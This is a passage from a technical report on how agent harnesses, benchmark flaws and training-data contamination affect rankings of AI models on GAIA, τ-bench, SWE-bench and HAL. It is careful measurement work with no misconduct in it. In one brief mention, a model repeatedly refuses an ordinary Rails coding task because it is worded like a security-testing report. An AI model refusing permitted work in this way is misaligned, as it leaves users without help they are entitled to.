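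A harness can also hide a gap between two models by doing the repair work itself. In a related test with five runs per model, one harness handled retries, page numbers, duplicates and submission. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini both got perfect scores because there was almost nothing left for them to get wrong. When the models had to do this work themselves, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 and GPT-4o mini scored zero.

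Later training seems to improve recovery, too. Qin and colleagues compared base models with their finished versions and counted how often each revised its code after a failed test. The share rose from 32% to 64% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 28% to 57% for MiMo-V2.5. The finished MiMo also left its code unchanged in only 1.6% of runs, compared with 34.7% for its base model. However, the base models ran in a modified harness that gave them the opening steps of each task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

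### Failures that logs can reveal

Some gaps come from one kind of failure rather than from generally weaker work. The maintainers of Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, test models on tasks from their own field. Only a quarter of Claude Fable 5's failed runs had touched the files that needed fixing, compared with nearly 80% of the GPT-5.6 models' failed runs (Ruby on Rails, 2026). Better search tools might help Fable 5 more than the GPT-5.6 models. The maintainers call this pattern a hint rather than a rule, because each model failed only a handful of times.

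They also found that visible habits, such as running the tests 20 times instead of three, didn't predict success. Models wrote more tests on harder tasks, so a comparison that ignores difficulty could make testing look harmful. If one model tests more than the other, an evaluator should compare them on the same tasks before treating testing as the cause of the difference.

Refusals may also explain why two models differ. According to Ruby on Rails, Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a Rails task worded like a security-testing report, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report. That looks more like a change in refusals than in programming ability. Terminal-Bench attributes most of the remaining errors on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to refusals and overlong outputs. Counting these separately for each model takes little work and could explain a few points of a gap.

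Two models from one developer can solve the same number of tasks but fail on different ones. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that in July 2026, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks on Senior SWE-Bench, but had only 13 of those in common and solved 55 different tasks between them. Some of this difference is chance, so it would take repeated runs to show whether the two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, have different strengths.

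### The GAIA harness study

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a harness changes the performance gaps between Claude models. Starace tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search and reasoning. The study was preregistered, meaning that Starace published the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. It used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

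The three harnesses organize the work differently:

- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-actor-rater gives the same model three roles. The planner writes the next steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- Planner-executor has the model write a full plan without tools, then carry it out in a fresh context.

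On level 2, the harder set, the models scored as follows. The table leaves out runs that a software defect spoiled.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |

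The gaps between the Claude siblings, in points, depend heavily on both the harness and the level:

| Gap | Level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus over Sonnet | 1 | 17.0 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Opus over Sonnet | 2 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 11.4 |
| Sonnet over Haiku | 1 | 20.1 | 30.6 | 56.1 |
| Sonnet over Haiku | 2 | 20.9 | 23.7 | 46.5 |

Haiku did much worse in planner-executor than in the other planning harness, while Sonnet scored about the same in both. Haiku may write poor plans when it can't look anything up first, and planner-executor has no rater to catch the result. Starace did not test that explanation.

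The main result is that Opus scored 55.8% on level 2 in ReAct and 83.7% in planner-actor-rater, a harness effect of 28 points (95% interval 21 to 36). Starace had predicted an effect of at least 10 points for some model on level 1, and Haiku's 23-point effect confirmed this. Another prediction, that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, seemed to fail. The range between the best and worst harness shrank with model strength on level 1, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on level 2, where it was 26 for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Harness effects also differed between models in a statistical test (p < 0.0001).

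Starace suggests that a poor harness wastes more of a strong model's ability on hard tasks, or that the easier questions leave strong models little room to improve. The data can't show which explanation is right. They may not even show that the original prediction was wrong, because the harnesses also differed in their tools.

ReAct came with a web browser that the model had to operate itself. The two planning harnesses had a web-search tool, usually the model provider's own, and a text editor. The 28 points therefore combine the effects of the loop and the tools. The tools could easily account for the larger part, since models averaged 22 tool calls per level 2 attempt in ReAct, compared with 9 in planner-actor-rater and 6 in planner-executor.

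The two planning harnesses offer the fair comparison because they had identical tools. Switching between them changed Opus's level 2 score by only 1.3 points and Sonnet's by 3.5, but Haiku's by 26.2. The level 1 changes were similar, at 2.9, 0.5 and 25.0 points respectively. The weakest Claude model was by far the most sensitive to the switch, as Starace predicted. However, this interpretation was made after the results were known and rests on a single pair of harnesses. The pattern is also less clear for other companies' models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by 10.9 points on level 2 and GPT-5.5 by 4.3.

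The software defect also makes the 28-point figure less certain. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software kit could not read, which spoiled 314 runs, all with Claude models in the planning harnesses. These included 43 of Opus's 258 level 2 runs in planner-actor-rater. The harness effect falls to 14 points if those 43 runs are counted as failures and rises to about 31 if they are counted as successes.

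Starace treats the figures without the spoiled runs as the corrected ones, but they may be too favorable to the planning harnesses. The error tended to occur after the software had removed earlier web addresses from a long history, and long runs are probably more common on hard questions. Excluding the spoiled runs would therefore make the remaining questions easier on average. It also changes the order of two models from the same developer. On level 1 in planner-executor, Opus leads Sonnet by 4.1 points without the spoiled runs but trails by 2.6 if they count as failures.

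Starace had planned to leave reasoning on but ran every model with it off, because costs were unpredictable in pilot runs. This keeps the settings equal but makes the results less relevant to how people use these models. A model that reasons before each action already does some planning, so a harness that forces it to plan might help it less.

Two other predictions had mixed results. One was that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct on level 2 but not on level 1. This held fairly well for the Claude models, but Gemini and GPT-5.5 showed no clear gain on level 2. The other was that planner-executor would help on questions with attached documents. It didn't, though there were only 16 such questions.

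The study also found that level 2 attempts with at least one tool error still ended in a correct answer 38% of the time in ReAct, 57% in planner-actor-rater and 51% in planner-executor. A rater could plausibly catch more mistakes, but different tools also produce different errors, some of which are easier to recover from. Haiku accounted for 27 of the 33 attempts that hit the input limit, all of them in planner-actor-rater.

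The cheaper of a developer's two models can cost more per correct answer. In ReAct on level 1, Sonnet cost $0.44 per correct answer and Opus cost $0.24, because Sonnet used more tokens and got fewer answers right.

### A small test on τ-bench

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. Each model attempted the same 15 shop tasks once in each harness, and Haiku played the customer in every run.

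| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 1 task |
| Few-shot | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 3 tasks |
| Act | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 1 task |
| ReAct | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 1 task |

Few-shot, which adds worked examples to the prompt, tripled the gap. Any explanation, such as Haiku copying the examples too literally, would be speculation. Kapoor and colleagues also found test tasks among this harness's examples, though in the airline file rather than the shop file.

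But any explanation is premature. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues repeated Sonnet's tool-calling runs with identical settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, or from 11 tasks to 13. If the table used the second score, the tool-calling gap would also be three tasks, and the few-shot gap would no longer stand out.

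## Checking whether the order survives a change of harness

When CAIS moved GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions from Terminus 2 to Codex, GPT-5.4 stayed first, but the mini and nano versions swapped places. Those two scored within 1.5 points of each other in both harnesses. Whether an order survives a change of harness depends on how large the gaps between scores are and how differently the change affects each model's score.

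### When a harness can change the order

If a new harness adds ten points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same. A harness that helps weak models more than strong ones narrows the gaps, but two models swap places only if the change of harness favors the weaker one by more than the original gap between their scores.

Let g be M₁'s average lead over M₂ across all the harnesses of interest, and let σ_MH be the standard deviation of the model–harness interaction, in points. If the interactions are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen harness puts M₂ ahead is

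P(reversal) = Φ(−g / (√2 × σ_MH))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose σ_MH is 3 points. Then M₂ comes out ahead in 32% of harnesses if M₁'s average lead is 2 points, in 12% if it is 5 points, and in about 1% if it is 10 points. Luck in the runs would add more reversals.

For a whole grid of models and harnesses, the variance of the scores splits into three parts:

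Var[B(M, H)] = σ²_M + σ²_H + σ²_MH

Here σ²_M is the variance of the models' averages, σ²_H is the variance of the harnesses' averages, and σ²_MH is the variance of the interaction. When all the models run in the same harness, σ²_H doesn't affect their order, however large it is. Whether the order survives a change of harness depends on how large σ²_MH is compared with σ²_M. On a leaderboard that mixes harnesses, σ²_H also affects the order.

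In HAL's data, a change of harness sometimes affects models evenly and sometimes unevenly. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalyzed the leaderboard and compared HAL's generalist harness with specialist ones. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific research, the specialist harness consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the specialist harness helped some models and hurt others.

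### The case that harnesses matter more than models

Zhang and colleagues argue that when models of similar strength perform long tasks, the harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. Part of their argument borrows from control engineering. They treat the harness as the controller of the whole system because the model sees only what the harness puts in its context. The harness determines how soon a failure appears in that context and how much useful information is lost from it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but they argue that it does not improve the response to a mistake once it happens.

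That last step goes too far. In the page-fetching test described earlier, GPT-4o recovered from the same error in 14 of 30 runs even though the harness didn't change, so recovery must depend partly on what the model does.

They also cite public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard harness, a range of 4.9 points, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. Adding a search tool called WarpGrep reportedly put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. But the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points to each model's score, so if both models had it, it could change their order only if they were already within about a tenth of a point of each other. The reported change in order is therefore poor evidence of an interaction between model and harness.

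Their main evidence comes from running every combination of model and harness twice on each of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal harness keeps the full history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool. The improved harness summarizes old steps, retrieves relevant ones and retries failed tools. The full harness also has the model check its work after every step, watches for repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint. The table gives pass rates in percent and variances in squared percentage points.

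| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

The variance across harnesses averages 18.48 and the variance across models averages 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Switching harnesses changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed the score by at most 5 points.

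The order of the models also changed. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine chances for two models to swap places, and they swapped in six.

### How much the grid proves

The better harnesses seem to help models in general, since all three models improved at each step from minimal to full. The ratio and the reversals are much weaker evidence than they seem.

The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are in the grid. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and designed the harnesses to differ widely. If they had replaced Kimi K2.6 with a model that scored 20 points below GPT-5.4 in every harness, the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to about 0.2. This doesn't refute their claim, which they limit to models of similar strength, but it means the 7.8 is little evidence about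 models in general.

Most of the variance in the grid also has nothing to do with the order. Splitting it into the three parts gives:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 16.7 | 88% |
| Model–harness interaction | 1.8 | 9% |
| Model | 0.6 | 3% |

The harness part is the gain that all the models share. The interaction is about three times the model part, which would be enough to change the models' ranking if both numbers were accurate.

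The gaps between models within each harness are probably too small to rule out luck. Each cell of the grid has 200 runs, which gives a standard error of at least about 3.5 points. Those runs cover only 100 different tasks, so if the second run of each task adds little new information, the error is closer to 4.9 points. By the earlier rule of thumb, a gap between two models would have to reach about 7 points to rule out luck, and the largest gap within any of the three harnesses is 5 points.

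The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point. That is surprisingly close for 100 tasks, given that Bjarnason and colleagues saw a spread of 2 to 6 points among ten identical runs of all 500. Even if the agreement is genuine, it doesn't show how the models would score on a different 100 tasks.

Six reversals could also easily arise by chance. If the order in each harness were random, each of the nine comparisons would have a 50% chance of reversing, for an average of 4.5 reversals. Six is the most that three models and three harnesses allow, because each pair of models can reverse in at most two of its three comparisons. Random orders would reach that maximum 47% of the time. The count is also unstable, since in the first of the two runs only three of the nine comparisons reversed and two of the gaps were exact ties.

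All the scores are also rather low for a benchmark on which frontier models have passed 80%. The setup limited every run to 50 steps and each reply to 4,096 tokens, which may have held back all three models. The grid cost only about $216 in model fees. Running all 500 tasks would have cost perhaps five times as much and been a much better test.

The results are consistent with harnesses changing the order of closely matched models, but almost as consistent with three equally good models and no interaction between model and harness. The tests on SWE-bench submissions are stronger evidence that such interactions exist, even though the versions of some of those harnesses changed.

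### Comparisons in which the order held

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Final Scores* that the order stayed the same on much longer tasks. They gave agents 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or improving a model's training, with 2 to 12 hours for each. A program scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting point and an expert's solution. Three models ran in Claude Code, in their native harnesses and in OpenCode, with three attempts per task. The averages below for OpenCode and the native harnesses combine the study's category scores.

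| Model | Claude Code | Native harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.678 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.642 | 0.632 |

The order was the same each time, and it did not change when Li, Yang and colleagues counted only the best of the three attempts. Opus has only two separate results because Claude Code is its native harness.

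The models started fairly far apart in Claude Code, where each was 0.076 ahead of the next. The largest harness effect was smaller, at 0.055, but switching from Claude Code to another harness still cut GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi nearly in half. If the two models had started 0.03 apart, the same changes would have reversed their order. They did swap places on smaller groups of tasks. On the seven model-development tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 led by 0.056 in Claude Code and trailed by 0.107 in OpenCode, though with so few tasks, some of that difference is probably luck.

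*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether an evaluator can run a new agent system on only some of a benchmark's tasks and still rank it correctly. Ndzomga uses earlier results to choose the tasks, then compares the order of the systems on those tasks with their order on the full benchmark. The paper reports stable rankings across 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, but it does not test whether models keep their order when the harness changes. In one test, Ndzomga chose the tasks without any results from a particular harness, then ranked the agent systems that used it.

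With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation averaged between 0.90 and 0.96 in all five kinds of test (1 would be a perfect match). Predictions of the actual scores held up much less well. The share of variation they explained fell from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.65 when the harness was new. Ndzomga suggests that a new harness tends to shift and stretch the scores:

full score ≈ α × (score on the chosen tasks) + β + error

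Any positive α keeps the order intact if the errors are small, whereas predicting the score requires the right values of α and β.

The selection rule that worked best overall keeps the tasks that earlier agent systems solved between 30% and 70% of the time. A task with pass rate p gives information about ability in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10%. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the rank correlation in an unseen harness still averaged 0.93. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it was 0.98 with 39 of the 89 tasks. A run of one agent system on the HAL benchmarks costs roughly $800, of which the filter would save about $450. The filter doesn't work on every benchmark. Only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, fell in the 30% to 70% range.

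None of this shows that models keep their order when the harness changes. Ndzomga compares two scores from the same agent system in the same harness, one on the chosen tasks and one on the full benchmark that includes them. If a new harness reversed two models, it would probably reverse them on both, and the correlation would still be high. Ndzomga argues that a harness can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one, and that harnesses tuned to one family of models may be a minority. Both ideas are plausible, but the study doesn't test them.

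### How reliably benchmarks rank models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, address the question more directly. They use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as a mixture of real differences and accidents of the test. The ranking reliability of a benchmark with n tasks and h harnesses is

reliability = σ²_M / [σ²_M + σ²_MT/n + σ²_MH/h + σ²_R/(nh)]

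The new terms are σ²_MT, which measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and σ²_R, which covers luck and everything else. There is no term for the general effect of the harness because it shifts every model's score equally.

The variances are in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], rather than percentage points. This scale sets σ²_R at π²/3, or about 3.29. Suppose the other variances are 0.5 for models, 1.0 for the model–task term and 0.3 for the model–harness interaction. With 100 tasks in one harness, the reliability is

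0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01 + 0.3 + 0.033) = 0.59

Other designs give:

| Design | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks in one harness | 100 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 tasks in one harness | 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 34 tasks in each of three harnesses | 102 | 0.76 |

Running ten times as many tasks hardly improves reliability, because the interaction term stays at 0.3. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability would reach only 0.625. Using three harnesses cuts the interaction term to 0.1 with almost the same number of runs as the first design.

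Reliability is the squared correlation between the measured scores and the true ones. If both follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.59 means that about 78% of pairs of models are in the right order, and 0.76 means about 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

If the aim is instead to rank agent systems, the harness and its fit with the model count as real differences between systems. Their variance therefore moves to the numerator, and only the tasks and luck remain as error. If the harness variance is 0.6 and the harness–task variance is 1.0, ranking agent systems on the same 100 tasks has a reliability of 0.96.

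Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 runs on HAL, covering nine benchmarks, 13 harnesses and 54 models. They counted each reasoning setting as a separate model. The table also gives the agreement between harnesses, which is the expected correlation between the results of two randomly chosen harnesses on the same models and tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Agreement between harnesses |
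|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| SciCode | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| GAIA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
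| Online Mind2Web (using live websites) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The benchmarks' reliability is 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking agent systems but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. By the same conversion as before, 0.84 means that about 87% of pairs of models are in the right order, and 0.15 means about 63%.

Adding more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability for models most on τ-bench, by at most 0.10. GAIA, which already has 165 tasks, would gain less than 0.01. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode are already above 0.75, and adding tasks would not bring any other benchmark past that level.

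The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses. The table gives average estimates of the agreement between harnesses. The median estimate is 0.15 for Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95). The data are enough to distinguish those two benchmarks but provide little information about the order of the ones in between.

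Some of the measured interaction may also come from the faulty connection in HAL's generalist harness that probably caused o3's score of 0%. That harness appears on eight of the nine benchmarks, so rankings might agree better across harnesses that all work properly.

SciCode's high reliability also calls for caution, because every model solved less than a tenth of its tasks, and at such low scores a difference of a few tasks can produce a large difference in log-odds. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the order of models on SciCode stayed largely the same when the harness changed, while the order on most of the other benchmarks did not. They used the same leaderboard, so their result is a check on the method rather than independent evidence.

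Harnesses also differ in which tasks they help with, as Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench suggested. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the harness than with the model.

### Pooling several benchmarks

An evaluator who wants to know which models are better at agent tasks in general can spread the same number of tasks over several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that using all nine HAL benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 without adding tasks.

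Their variance estimates show where the gain comes from. The variance of the lasting differences between models is about 0.61. The fit between a model and a benchmark adds 0.27 of error, its fit with a harness adds 0.13, and its fit with a harness on a particular benchmark adds 0.30. With one harness and unlimited tasks from one benchmark, the reliability would be

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) ≈ 0.47

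Nine benchmarks divide the two benchmark-specific terms by nine:

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.03 + 0.13 + 0.03) ≈ 0.76

The projected figures are slightly lower because the number of tasks is limited. The 0.13 stays the same however many benchmarks there are, and only more harnesses can reduce it.

Pooling can also save money. The full HAL evaluation cost more than $47,000, while 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. To check this approach, Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 tasks at random from each benchmark. The resulting orders had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the order from all the data, but models still moved four places on average, and the top model changed in about a sixth of the draws.

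Pooling is useful only for someone who wants a general ranking. A model that is unusually good at coding gets less credit for it in a pooled ranking, which is a drawback for a company that needs a coding agent. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard reduced reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, so adding a weak benchmark may help less than the formula suggests. A separate analysis of Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks from many benchmarks, showed a similar benefit from breadth.

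If the pooled estimates capture something lasting about the models, they should match results from outside HAL. Hardy and colleagues compared four outside benchmarks with two HAL rankings, one based on the simple average of each model's scores and the other on estimates that adjust for tasks and harnesses. Before each comparison, they removed any part of HAL that overlapped with the outside benchmark. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

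| Outside benchmark | Models compared | Simple average | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard v4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The adjusted ranking matched all four outside benchmarks better than the simple average did, with an average τ of 0.79 compared with 0.46. It put about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the benchmarks did, compared with about 73% for the simple average. With so few models, none of the four differences is statistically significant on its own. The consistent direction is encouraging, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

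### Why the studies disagree

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different sets of models and harnesses. The next table uses the reliability formula to show how much that matters. It assumes 100 tasks in one harness, keeps the earlier values for the model–task term and luck, and changes only the spread of the models and the size of the interaction.

| | Small interaction (σ²_MH = 0.05) | Large interaction (σ²_MH = 0.3) |
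|---|---|---|
| Models far apart (σ²_M = 0.5) | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Models close together (σ²_M = 0.05) | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Zhang and colleagues chose closely matched models and very different harnesses, so their experiment probably belongs at the bottom right, where almost any order could appear. The comparison on research tasks is nearer the top left, because its models are clearly separated and its harnesses are mature and share many features. HAL is nearer the top right, because it covers a wide range of models but compares specialist harnesses with a generalist one that sometimes worked badly.

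How widely the models differ also explains why studies disagree about whether harnesses matter more than models. In the pooled HAL data, the variance is about 0.61 for models and 0.62 for harnesses, a ratio of roughly 1 rather than 7.8. The harness figure is very imprecise, so the true ratio could be well above or below 1. Gundlach and colleagues concluded from the same leaderboard that harnesses explain more of the variation than models, but they compared performance at a given price. Stronger models usually cost more, so holding price constant removes some of the difference between models.

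Agreement between harnesses also depends on the benchmark, though it's less clear why. It is low on the two web benchmarks, Online Mind2Web and AssistantBench, and on GAIA, which also relies on web search. Success on these tasks may depend heavily on how the harness searches for pages and shows them to the model, and some models may perform better than others with a poor browser tool. CORE-Bench Hard has a wider range of scores than the other HAL benchmarks, so a change of harness is less likely to change the order of the models.

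A benchmark's reliability can also fall as models improve. The estimates from Hardy and colleagues apply to the 54 models in their data, and a benchmark that ranks those models well may fail to rank a few top models with nearly equal scores. CORE-Bench Hard had the highest reliability for models in the HAL data, but Claude Opus 4.6 has solved all 39 tasks in the corrected version, so a better model could not score higher.

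## Checking that the tasks and grading are sound

Flawed tasks or grading can make a ranking misleading even when every model has the same harness and settings and there are enough runs to rule out luck. The tests might fail correct work or pass incorrect work, the instructions might omit something the grader checks, or a model's training data might have included the answers.

These faults don't always change the order of the models. Suppose a share f of the tasks is faulty, and a model passes a share g of the sound tasks and a share b of the faulty ones. Its score is

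score = (1 − f) × g + f × b

If no model can pass the faulty tasks, every score falls but the ranking stays the same. The ranking also stays the same if all the models pass the faulty tasks equally often. It changes only if a model that does worse on the sound tasks passes enough more of the faulty ones to make up the difference.

### Tests that reject correct work

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required particular details of the solution, and in another 26 they checked for features missing from the task description. The 82 faulty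 tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark, though OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

One of the 82 tasks is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another task describes one bug in a SymPy function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs.

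Models evidently pass many of these 82 faulty tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than 90% of the tasks in Liu and Han's tests. If no model could pass the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6% and the order would be unaffected. Because models do pass them, the order can change. If M₁ led M₂ by 2 points, or about eight tasks, on the other 418, M₂ would still take first place by passing nine more of the faulty tasks than M₁. It might do so because it is good at guessing what developers call their functions, or because it remembers the original fix.

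OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Of these, AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. This category is narrower than OpenAI's, which also includes tasks with tests that are too easy to pass.

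### Unclear instructions

Sometimes the test is reasonable but the instructions don't give the agent enough information to pass it. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent must run an old version of Windows in an emulator that can receive keystrokes from other programs. The test looks for the control connection at one file path, which the instructions don't give. In a SWE-bench Pro task described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specify one space, but the hidden test requires two.

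*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for such faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. Experts who checked 56 of the major faults fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. In a separate test, a similar audit found 14 of 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had fixed independently. The method therefore produces some false alarms and misses some real faults, so 25.7% is a rough estimate.

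The same study also recalculated public leaderboards without the flagged tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, removing every task with a major or minor fault raised most of the leading scores by 11 to 13 points. The top three systems kept their ranks, but others moved by up to eight places. An agent from EPAM fell from 5th to 13th, and an agent from Sonar using Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 15th to 7th.

Those moves are less significant than they look. EPAM's agent had led Sonar's by 10 tasks and now trailed by at most three, so it must have solved about a dozen more of the removed tasks than Sonar's did. But the systems from 4th to 15th place were within a point of each other after the removal, so their new order is no more reliable than the old one. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed only the tasks with major faults, most systems moved by no more than two places.

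Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides a more interesting case, because two harnesses appear on its leaderboard with the same two models:

| Agent system | All tasks | Without major faults | Without any flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode + Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| Terminus-KIRA + Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| ForgeCode + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| Terminus-KIRA + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.8% | 82.2% | 87.5% |

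ForgeCode's 7-point advantage with Opus 4.6 disappears when the flagged tasks are removed. ForgeCode may be better at meeting requirements that the instructions leave out, which its developers could have learned from the public tasks. Or the flagged tasks may be mostly hard ones, where a better harness has the most room to help. Reading ForgeCode's successful runs on those tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

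### Tests that accept wrong work

Developers wrote most SWE-bench tests to check their own fixes, so a different solution can be wrong and still pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used language models to write tests for code that the original tests had missed, then generated plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to catch them.

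The top 30 systems had produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and the ranking changed because systems lost different shares of their successes. The leader, an agent called TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to 5th place. The second-place system fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and moved into first. With 500 tasks, its 3.2-point lead over TRAE could still be due to chance.

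The stronger tests may be too strict in places. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests on 53 tasks because the tests depended on details of the original fix. Their main example is also debatable. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program, and the new test uses a password that isn't text. In Yu and colleagues' summary, the task doesn't mention such passwords, so OpenAI's reviewers might have called this test unfair. An earlier project, UTBoost, strengthened the tests on only 10 tasks and lowered TRAE's score by one point. The share of passing solutions that are wrong is therefore very uncertain, though it is unlikely to be zero.

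### Tasks and answers seen in training

Because SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, a model may have seen the bug report, the fix or both in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task after seeing only its ID number.

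Memorization can help a model pass a faulty test. The hidden tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, which gave it the information missing from the description. A model with equal programming skill but no memory of Django's release notes would probably have failed.

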